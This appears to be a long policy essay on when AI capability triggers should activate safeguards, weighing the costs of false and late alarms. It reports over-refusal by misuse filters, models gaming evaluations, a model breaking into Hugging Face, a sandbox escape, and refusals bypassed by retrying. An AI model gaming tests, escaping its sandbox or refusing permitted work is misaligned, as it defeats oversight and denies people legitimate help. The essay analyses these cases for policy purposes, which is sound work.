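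A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly, because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, while the benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay hardly reduces them. When damage is smaller than output, faster growth instead justifies more adoption, although adoption should still be gradual.

I wouldn't put much weight on the 40 and 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the two technologies start out equally good, so society loses very little by waiting at first. With 2.6% growth, even the safest sectors would wait about 18 years under their condition. If the new technology started out 20% better, those sectors would switch after about three years. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress that the right values are very uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

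*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover harms by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. In its two-period model, each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ, and gives the second period a weight of δ. Without learning, the planner should adopt AI only if μ is below b/d.

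If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully whenever

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its algebra gives a plus. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit rises from 25% without learning to 39% with it. Between 25% and 39%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period in order to learn.

A planner should be more cautious when adoption can't be reversed. Full adoption is then best only if μ ≤ b/((1 + δ)d − δb), which is 15% in this example. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 20% should adopt about 69% of the way in the first period, and one who puts it at 27% should adopt about 45%. The second planner wouldn't adopt at all without the prospect of learning. Gans concludes that adoption should stop altogether at (1 + 2δ)b/((1 + δ)d + δb), or 33% here, but under his own payoff function, even the best partial rollout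 is worse than no rollout once the chance of harm exceeds about 29%.

Gans also works out what happens if the evidence comes from a laboratory instead. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes adoption in the first period. An "optimist" here is a planner who would adopt AI without further evidence.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence comes from use** | Faster | Optimist slows down; pessimist may speed up |
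| **Evidence comes from the laboratory** | No change | Optimist slows down; pessimist doesn't change |

Which assumption fits better depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, but may miss harms that emerge only when many people change their behaviour. Laboratory tests can't show, for example, how a chatbot will affect a whole school system over five years. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits better for weapons advice, because the evidence from use could be an attack, and researchers can study much of the risk with harmless substitutes before release.

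A small, closely watched release can produce some real-world evidence without exposing everyone to the risks. Gans recommends roughly this in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, which argues for small-scale experiments over a pause. Acemoglu and Lensman arrive at a similar approach, a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-damage sectors can use the technology freely while high-damage sectors wait until a set date.

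A regulator may not know which account of learning is right. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the policy with the best worst-case result across every possible learning process. They find that it combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation. For anyone designing a trigger, this means a cap on early deployment can be sensible even if nobody knows how quickly the evidence will arrive.

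### Fewer false alarms mean slower detection

Evidence about a model often arrives as a stream of test results and reports of misuse, each weak on its own. Statisticians call the task of noticing when such a stream has changed "quickest change detection". In 1954, E. S. Page published a method for it called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", to help factory inspectors notice when a machine had started making more faulty parts.

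Suppose a developer checks the latest version of a model every week. The check comes back positive 20% of the time when the model is below the danger level and 80% of the time when it is above. The developer keeps a score that starts at 0, rises by one after each positive result and falls by one after each negative, but never drops below 0. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen number. Negative results cancel out occasional false positives, but a run of true positives quickly raises the score.

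The table gives the average time to a false alarm if the model stays harmless, and the average delay if it crosses the danger level while the score is at 0.

| Check | Alarm score | Time to a false alarm | Delay in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2 | 30 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Weekly | 3 | 135 weeks | 4.5 weeks |
| Weekly | 4 | 560 weeks | 6.1 weeks |
| Twice a week | 4 | 280 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
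| Weekly, with a better test (10% and 90%) | 3 | 1,020 weeks | 3.6 weeks |

Raising the alarm score from 3 to 4 makes false alarms about a quarter as common but adds more than a week and a half to the delay. Better analysis of the same results won't avoid this trade-off. Gary Lorden and George Moustakides later proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, no other method has a shorter worst-case delay than Page's.

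Only more or better evidence can both lengthen the time to a false alarm and shorten the delay in catching a change. Compared with checking weekly at an alarm score of 3, checking twice a week at a score of 4 roughly doubles the time to a false alarm and still catches the change sooner. With the more accurate test, the time to a false alarm is even longer.

In the early 1960s, Albert Shiryaev studied how to detect a change when the observer starts with a probability that it will happen at any given time. The best policy is to sound the alarm once the probability that the change has already happened passes a threshold. That threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm would do and how much each week's delay would do, so it should be lower when dangerous capabilities spread quickly.

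The example is simpler than real AI testing. It assumes that test results are independent and that the model crosses the danger level in one jump. Repeating the same questions won't provide independent results. If ability rises gradually, the first results above the danger level will look much like those just below it, so detection will take longer.

### How much proof should a rule require?

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may adopt a useless or even harmful policy, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes some approaches that require safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and others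 that make developers supply evidence of safety before they release a model.

Waiting helps only if the evidence improves, and in one respect it has got worse. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so pre-release tests could miss dangerous abilities. A developer that delays a decision for a year might therefore end up with a more capable model and less trustworthy tests.

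In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors argue that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should also speed up the production of evidence. This is more demanding than telling governments to wait for others to do the research.

Others appeal to evidence mainly to oppose regulation based on speculative risks. For instance, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published a piece called "Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In their view, AI regulation should first help people identify and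 study the risks.

Under the cost-loss rule, a government that requires 95% confidence in danger before it acts is behaving as if the safeguards cost 95% as much as the harm they would prevent. That might be true of a ban on a useful model, but it is hard to believe of a reporting requirement or a few weeks of testing. Optimists have a reasonable argument for a higher standard when a rule will be difficult to repeal, because the government would then be giving up the option to change course later.

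The two sides agree on quite a lot. Both want policies that produce evidence, and Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group for the 2026 review. The two sides still disagree about what should happen before the evidence arrives. The answer depends more on the size and reversibility of the safeguard than on a general standard of proof.

### The lives lost while waiting

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped make AI risk a serious subject, has since given one of the strongest arguments against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when launching AI far more capable than people would be best for everyone now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation.

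In his simplest calculation, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, they have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives and live about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33%.

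Bostrom then allows the risk to fall as safety research advances. Waiting a year lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people die of other causes before they can benefit. If m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk falls, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, waiting about two and a half years and launching at a risk of 3.4% saves the most lives on average. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months, with a launch at 18.6%, because waiting longer would lose more lives than it saves on average.

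These results come from counting only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside how to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future. Someone who cares mainly about that risk would compare the AI risk with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, not with the ordinary death rate. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes this approach. If that yearly chance were 0.1%, and the AI risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 29 years instead of eight months. Both calculations use the same facts about AI, so better tests wouldn't settle the disagreement.

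An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. At the 97% limit, almost everyone would probably die, with only a small chance of extremely long lives instead. In later calculations, Bostrom gives extra years less value when a person already expects to live a long time, which makes the best delays longer, but not dramatically. He also notes that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people.

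Some critics worry less about the mathematics than about how people will use it. Bostrom says that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't support any particular policy, but a commenter on the forum LessWrong expects people to quote it as a general case for acceleration. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström already reads it as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

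The argument has limited force against the capability triggers that companies use now. A delay leads to Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day only if the delayed model would have prevented all of them. He doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then take time to reach people. A trigger that holds back one model for a month therefore leads to far fewer than 170,000 deaths a day, although the deaths from many such delays could add up.

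His advice about when to pause is more useful for setting triggers. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system itself, so a month's delay then should improve safety more than a month's delay several years earlier. He therefore favours moving quickly towards the capability and then, in many of his scenarios, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. That works only if the system is safe to keep in the laboratory while researchers study it, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that this is not guaranteed.

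## What does a premature trigger cost?

A premature trigger costs as much as a correct one because it imposes the same safeguards, but it prevents no harm. The published costs of safeguards (C in the cost-loss rule) therefore apply to false alarms too, even when people disagree about whether a particular alarm was false. A good filter can add as little as 1% to a model's computing bill, while holding a model back for a few months may lose a company much of its lead over its rivals.

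### Misuse filters

Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" are separate AI models that read a user's question and the main model's answer, and stop the exchange if it breaks written rules about, for instance, chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that these filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic added that the rise in refusals, equivalent to about 19 extra refusals in its random sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

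Sharma and colleagues thought the extra refusals and computing costs were low enough for practical use. A year later, another Anthropic team wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that they had "limited the deployment viability" of the first system. The team's replacement checks every exchange with very little extra computing, by reusing calculations the main model has already made, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that needs more. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. In a million harmless queries, that is about 500 refusals, compared with 3,800 extra refusals under the old system.

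Some safeguards add more overhead than this. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20%. An average over all users also hides the effect on people whose work is closest to dangerous subjects.

### Whom the filters refuse

Most people never ask a chatbot about toxins or viruses, so a filter can have a tiny average refusal rate and still obstruct a chemist every day. Anthropic's filters also became broader in 2026 as its Claude models became more capable. The company noticed several scientists and state-backed groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biology and blocked them, though it admitted that intent is hard to judge because vaccine and weapons research often use the same methods. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Claude Fable 5, a public model launched in June, does not answer "dual-use" biology questions,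 which could help either medicine or weapons. In Anthropic's own tests, an August update cut the number of biology questions that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%. It still sent that model questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which are important for developing drugs and vaccines. Such figures date quickly because, as seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns, Anthropic can retune the filter at any time without changing the model.

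bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post from September, describes one such refusal. A molecular biologist asked several models about a method of breaking open human cells in patients' samples, which helps laboratories find the DNA of whatever is infecting the patient. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four leading open-weight models. The biologist gave Opus 5 a mark of 75% and two of the open models 85%. One of those two, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, charged five cents for its answer, about twice what Opus 5.5 charged for refusing.

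A single question can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a refusal may hinder a researcher only slightly when another model will answer. In that case, the filter also gives little protection. In the cost-loss rule, the open models reduce both C and e.

*BioFirewall* (2026) gives refusal rates, from a test in which Claude models had to screen biological sequences for hazards.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused | Likelihood ratio of a refusal |
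|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 11.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | – |

Sonnet 5 refused about 6 more toxins in every 100 than Opus 4.8 did, but also 31 more harmless sequences in every 100. That is a poor tradeoff unless missing a toxin is far worse than refusing a harmless sequence. The result should also trouble people who worry about misuse, because screening sequences is one way to prevent it. These rates come from a prepared set of sequences, so they don't show how often the models refuse working scientists.

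Security researchers have a similar problem. According to Anthropic's help page, the requests that Fable 5 may pass to a weaker model include those to build exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system), and the filters produce false positives. Attackers write exploits, but defenders also write them to check whether a flaw is real.

The filters even hindered testing of Fable 5 itself. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic insisted on keeping users' prompts for 30 days. Pessimists should count the incomplete testing as a harm too, since they want outsiders to check the companies' claims.

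A hidden safeguard can do more damage than an open refusal. A user who knows that a filter has been triggered can at least try another model, but a researcher who doesn't know may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do, and waste weeks on it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research without telling users, and withdrew the policy after researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

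### Holding a model back

The best-known recent delay was to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic had its first models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X in October, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). In November, he wrote more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

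Amodei gave no dollar figure, and he had a reason to stress the sacrifice because he was answering a critic. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably also influenced the decision. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos to everyone in April anyway, the safety decision cost it less than four months of sales.

The prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its IPO is useful evidence because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic also warned of lost revenue, according to techtrenches.dev, a blog very critical of the company. In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training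 a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft.

These warnings show that the company considers the cost possible, but not how large it is. Companies going public usually list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's list is 93 pages long (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much the company is willing to pay for safety.

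Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak, which also reports that the research institute Epoch AI estimates open models are only about four months behind closed ones. A four-month hold can therefore use up much of the time when customers will pay extra for a model. However, customers who couldn't buy Mythos could still buy older Claude models, so Anthropic lost less than Mythos would have earned.

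A shorter delay doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would start training its next model at least six weeks late, and its shares rose about 7% that morning. techtrenches.dev infers that investors did not see six weeks as a cost, but concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

A delay also disadvantages other people. *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft among Anthropic's partners during the Mythos hold. Software makers outside the programme had to wait until June to search their own code with the model, although they benefited from any flaws that the partners fixed in shared software. The wait also kept the model from attackers, so it left defenders worse off overall only if the model would have helped them more than it would have helped attackers.

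How much a premature trigger harms patients depends on whether losing the model delays a treatment. If the model would speed up the discovery of a drug that will save 10,000 lives a year, and a month without the model delays the drug by a month, about 830 more people die. Long clinical trials don't prevent these deaths, but move them further into the future, when nobody will connect them with the trigger. The delay causes no such loss if the laboratory can use another model or is waiting for something else, such as money or volunteers. Nobody can say which of these situations is typical, so the size of the loss can't yet be estimated, but that is no reason to treat it as zero.

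### Rules and small developers

The cost of filters and delays grows with a company's sales, but much of the work of complying with a rule is the same for a company of any size. Suppose a rule requires five full-time staff for testing, reports and audits. They would be a sixth of the workforce at the 30-person start-up Painter described, but about 0.1% at Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees according to thezvi.

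Estimates of these costs can differ widely, as they did for the European Union's AI Act. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or about 5 to 9% of the system's value in total. The supporting study, led by the think tank CEPS, also estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Center for Data Innovation, 2021) used these figures to argue that a small business could face a bill of up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profits. CEPS researchers objected that many companies already had a quality-management system and would not have to pay for a new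 one.

Both sides used the same study. They disagreed mainly about how many companies would have to start from scratch, which is expensive. The estimates were also made for uses such as software that sorts job applications, and a capability trigger for frontier models would affect far fewer companies.

Lawmakers can reduce the burden by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which would spare Painter's start-up. Such an exemption works less well if a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. A company close to the revenue limit may also be reluctant to grow past it.

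techtrenches.dev applies the same complaint to Amodei's proposal that Congress require government testing and a waiting period for frontier models. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford such overhead, whereas a laboratory trying to catch up would pay the same with a fraction of the money. Established companies may therefore support a premature trigger because it hurts their challengers more than it hurts them. That is a reason to check their motives, but the trigger could still be justified.

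Uncertainty about what a government will do also does harm. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of a June US government order against Anthropic's released models, who warned of a "chilling effect" on research. He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in the same way, and foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. A trigger published in advance should do less of this damage than an unexpected order, even if both impose the same safeguards.

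### Does a false alarm weaken the next one?

The cost-loss rule treats each alarm separately. But if people stop responding after too many false alarms, a premature trigger also makes later misses more likely, so the threshold for an alarm should be higher than C/(eL).

Some of the best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes hurt more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio (the share of its warnings that no tornado followed) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%. They concluded that issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes would not by itself reduce casualties,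 because the extra false alarms would cancel out the gain.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings. Later researchers asked people how they responded, with mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such link. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more inclined to take shelter.

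In both surveys, people's beliefs about the local false-alarm ratio were only weakly related to the actual ratio. This makes the 2009 result harder to explain, because people can't deliberately discount warnings based on a ratio they don't know. They might still learn from experience to discount warnings without being able to state the ratio, or places with many false alarms might differ in some other way that makes tornadoes deadlier.

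An experiment avoids that problem because the researchers control the false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. Volunteers trusted the advice less when it had produced many false alarms, but modest changes in the false-alarm rate made little difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than those changes did. The effect seems real in some settings, but much less reliable than the 2009 figures alone suggest.

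Much of this may not apply to AI. A tornado warning is addressed to thousands of people, each of whom can ignore it. A capability trigger applies to one company, whose staff will find it harder to ignore if a law or a board requires them to act. People also learn within an hour that a tornado hasn't come, but when a model behind safeguards does no harm, it can be hard to tell whether the model was harmless or the safeguards worked. AI triggers have also fired too rarely for anyone to measure a trend.

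False alarms probably hurt a trigger's credibility most with the people who decide whether to keep it. A company's executives can rewrite a voluntary policy, and legislators can repeal a law, if they come to believe its alarms are always false. The road-ice experiment suggests an easy precaution. A developer that activates safeguards at a 5% chance of danger should say "5%", so that nobody can later claim it had said a disaster was certain.

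### GPT-2, the alarm that critics remember

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of English. The company published only a small version because it feared that people would use the model for propaganda, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had published their own copy, which they said anybody could make for about $50,000 of computing time.

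GPT-2 was harmless by today's standards, and critics use it to dismiss later warnings. techtrenches.dev calls Anthropic's recent announcements "the same song" that began in 2019, and notes that Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2. The blog also says this year's warnings have repeatedly appeared near product launches or fundraising, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this.

In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz defends OpenAI's 2019 decision. He considers the concern "highly reasonable" at the time because OpenAI did not know what it had built or how a cheap supply of plausible text would affect the world. The cost-loss rule supports him, since a false alarm can still have been worth raising. The staged release also did little harm. Researchers had a small version from the first day and waited nine months for the full one, and OpenAI was not yet selling its models. A stronger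 criticism is that the hold could do little to prevent misuse once outsiders could copy the model for $50,000.

Romero points out that OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it didn't know what the model could do, while Anthropic held Mythos back because it had already seen the model find thousands of serious software flaws. Critics who treat the two cases as the same ignore this difference in evidence.

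The false alarm over GPT-2 didn't stop people from taking the later warning about Mythos seriously, either. Some of the world's largest technology companies, which had the expertise to check Anthropic's claims, joined its programme to fix the flaws. These two cases prove very little, but they suggest that credibility suffers least when the people who must act can examine the evidence themselves.

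### Who pays, and whether they can get it back

| Cost | Size, where known | Who bears it | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for filters | 23.7% for Anthropic's first system, about 1% for the later one | Developer, and customers through prices | Yes, by switching the filter off, though the money already spent is gone |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.05% of ordinary traffic for the later system, but up to 38% in one biology test | Biologists, security researchers, independent testers | Mostly, by refining the filter or using another model |
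| Restricted access | Not measured | Defenders outside the chosen group | Access can widen later, but attacks suffered in the meantime can't be undone |
| Delay to a release | About four months for Mythos, with no published cost in dollars | Developer, customers, and patients if a treatment arrives later | A lost lead is hard to regain, and lost lives are permanent |
| Compliance with rules | About 5–9% of an average high-risk system's value in the EU estimate, and far more for a company starting from nothing | Small developers above all | A government can repeal the rule, but companies that closed may not return |
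| Lost credibility | Large in the 2009 tornado study, weak or absent in some later work | Everyone who depends on the next warning | Slowly, through accurate warnings and open evidence |

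## What does a late trigger cost?

A developer can end a false alarm by switching the safeguards off, but after a late trigger, people may already be using the dangerous capability by the time the developer switches them on. How much the safeguards still help depends on who has the capability by then.

### Three ways to be late

In the mildest case, the dangerous model runs only inside the company. The developer holds the only copy and can still add any safeguard. But staff and automated agents have already used the model without safeguards, and the weights have had only the security meant for a harmless model. OpenAI's model was at this stage when it broke into Hugging Face. Painter worries most about models that can automate AI research, because a developer that has one can no longer say how fast its next models will improve. The developer's earlier tests for other dangers would go out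 of date quickly, so missing one danger could lead to missing several more.

A late trigger is harder to remedy once the model's weights have been published or stolen. If customers can use the model only through the developer's online service, the developer can still add a filter, ban abusers and search its records for past misuse. It can do none of this once other people run their own copies, and the model's own refusals offer little protection. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

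A capability can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, the director of the White House science office has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Moonshot hasn't responded, and the accusation is unproven. If it is true, strong security for weights would not have stopped the copying, because distillation needs only ordinary access to a model's answers.

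The third possibility is that other developers already have the capability. One company's safeguards then prevent little harm, so e in the cost-loss rule may be close to zero. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven developers in China that release highly capable open-weight models.

Painter thinks companies will quite likely feel pressure to break their own limits because a rival has broken its limits. METR's original proposal had an escape clause for this. A company could continue if it believed that the risk was already intolerable and that stopping would make things worse, but it had to notify the authorities and argue for state intervention. Painter also wants the company to admit openly that it is no longer managing the risk adequately. He hopes that if several companies said so, governments would see a coordination problem that they know how to solve.

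### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows roughly how long a few companies can control a new capability before anyone can download it. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the results and counted an open model as level if it won at least 5% of the comparisons. That standard is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's score must be higher.

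Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That is a reason to distrust the shortest estimates, such as yaroslavvb's (2026) figure of 3.4 months for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, calculated from another general index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

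For a capability trigger, the lag on the dangerous skill matters more than the lag on general ability. Researchers have measured this lag best for hacking. In July 2026, AISI gave GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The model did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

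The network result is weaker evidence, because the institute has few such simulations and they contain no active defenders. The testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. The institute couldn't tell from its July result how soon open models would repeat those jumps.

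Z.ai's launch of the next GLM model, GLM-5.3, in August provided a partial answer. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that, like Mythos Preview, it can build complete attacks without human help. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing model and has an interest in showing that open rivals are dangerous. But the US standards agency NIST also put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, published by Epoch AI in October, estimates a longer lag for the same model. A separate estimate from Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six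 months, safety researchers find*, falls between the two.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter standard |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking, open models generally | 5.7 months |
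| NIST, in The Straits Times | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Four to seven months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag for hacking. AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, so the lag for weapons advice could be quite different.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a government test of hacking, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. For setting a trigger, it is more useful to know when an open model will pass the danger level than how far it trails the leaders, because it can pass that level while still far behind them.

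### Losing half the protected period

Suppose a closed model passes the danger level and an open-weight model with the same capability appears G months later. Safeguards on the closed model can keep the capability from attackers only during those G months. A trigger that fires t months late loses t/G of that period. If G is four months, a trigger that fires two months late loses half.

| Trigger fires | Lost with a 4-month lag | Lost with a 7-month lag |
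|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks late | 12% | 7% |
| 2 months late | 50% | 29% |
| 4 months late | 100% | 57% |

The most important assumption is that open developers don't follow the same rule. If a law made them hold back the same capability for another eight months, the protected period in the example would be 12 months, and a two-month delay would lose only a sixth of it. At present, little stops them from publishing. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai did hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

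The calculation also assumes that misuse does equal harm in every month. If attackers need time to learn what a model can do, and the rate of harm grows steadily from zero, only a quarter of the harm over four months occurs in the first two. If somebody steals the weights in the first week, the model is exposed to misuse for nearly the whole period, however promptly the developer acts afterwards.

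Published lags run from one release to another, but safeguards may start to matter before the first release. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, two months before it announced Mythos Preview and six months before GLM-5.3 came out. Safeguards against theft or misuse by insiders would have had about six months to work.

The optimist and the pessimist from the earlier example would disagree about the cost of a late trigger. Before any test, the pessimist expects safeguards to prevent $800 million of harm. If costs and losses are spread evenly over a four-month protected period, the pessimist expects a two-month delay to allow $400 million of that harm and save $25 million in safeguard costs, for a net cost of $375 million. The optimist expects the same delay to allow only $1.25 million of harm and save the same $25 million, and so would welcome it.

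If the safeguards have a large upfront cost, a late enough trigger can also require them when they are no longer worth the price, even if they would have been well worth it on time. Suppose the developer must spend the whole $50 million however late it starts. If half the period has passed, the safeguards prevent half as much harm, so the pessimist's threshold doubles from 0.625% to 1.25%.

### Security and laws take longer than the lag

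Anthropic can retune an existing misuse filter at any time, so a filter can start working long before a four-month protected period ends, but strong security for model weights can't be ready that quickly. Painter explains that many companies' policies borrow a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND. The third level should deter hacking groups without government backing, and the higher levels are meant to deter states. Experts disagree about whether a company can keep out a determined state or only delay it. In February 2025, Painter thought the protections needed for a model that automates AI research might not yet be technically possible.

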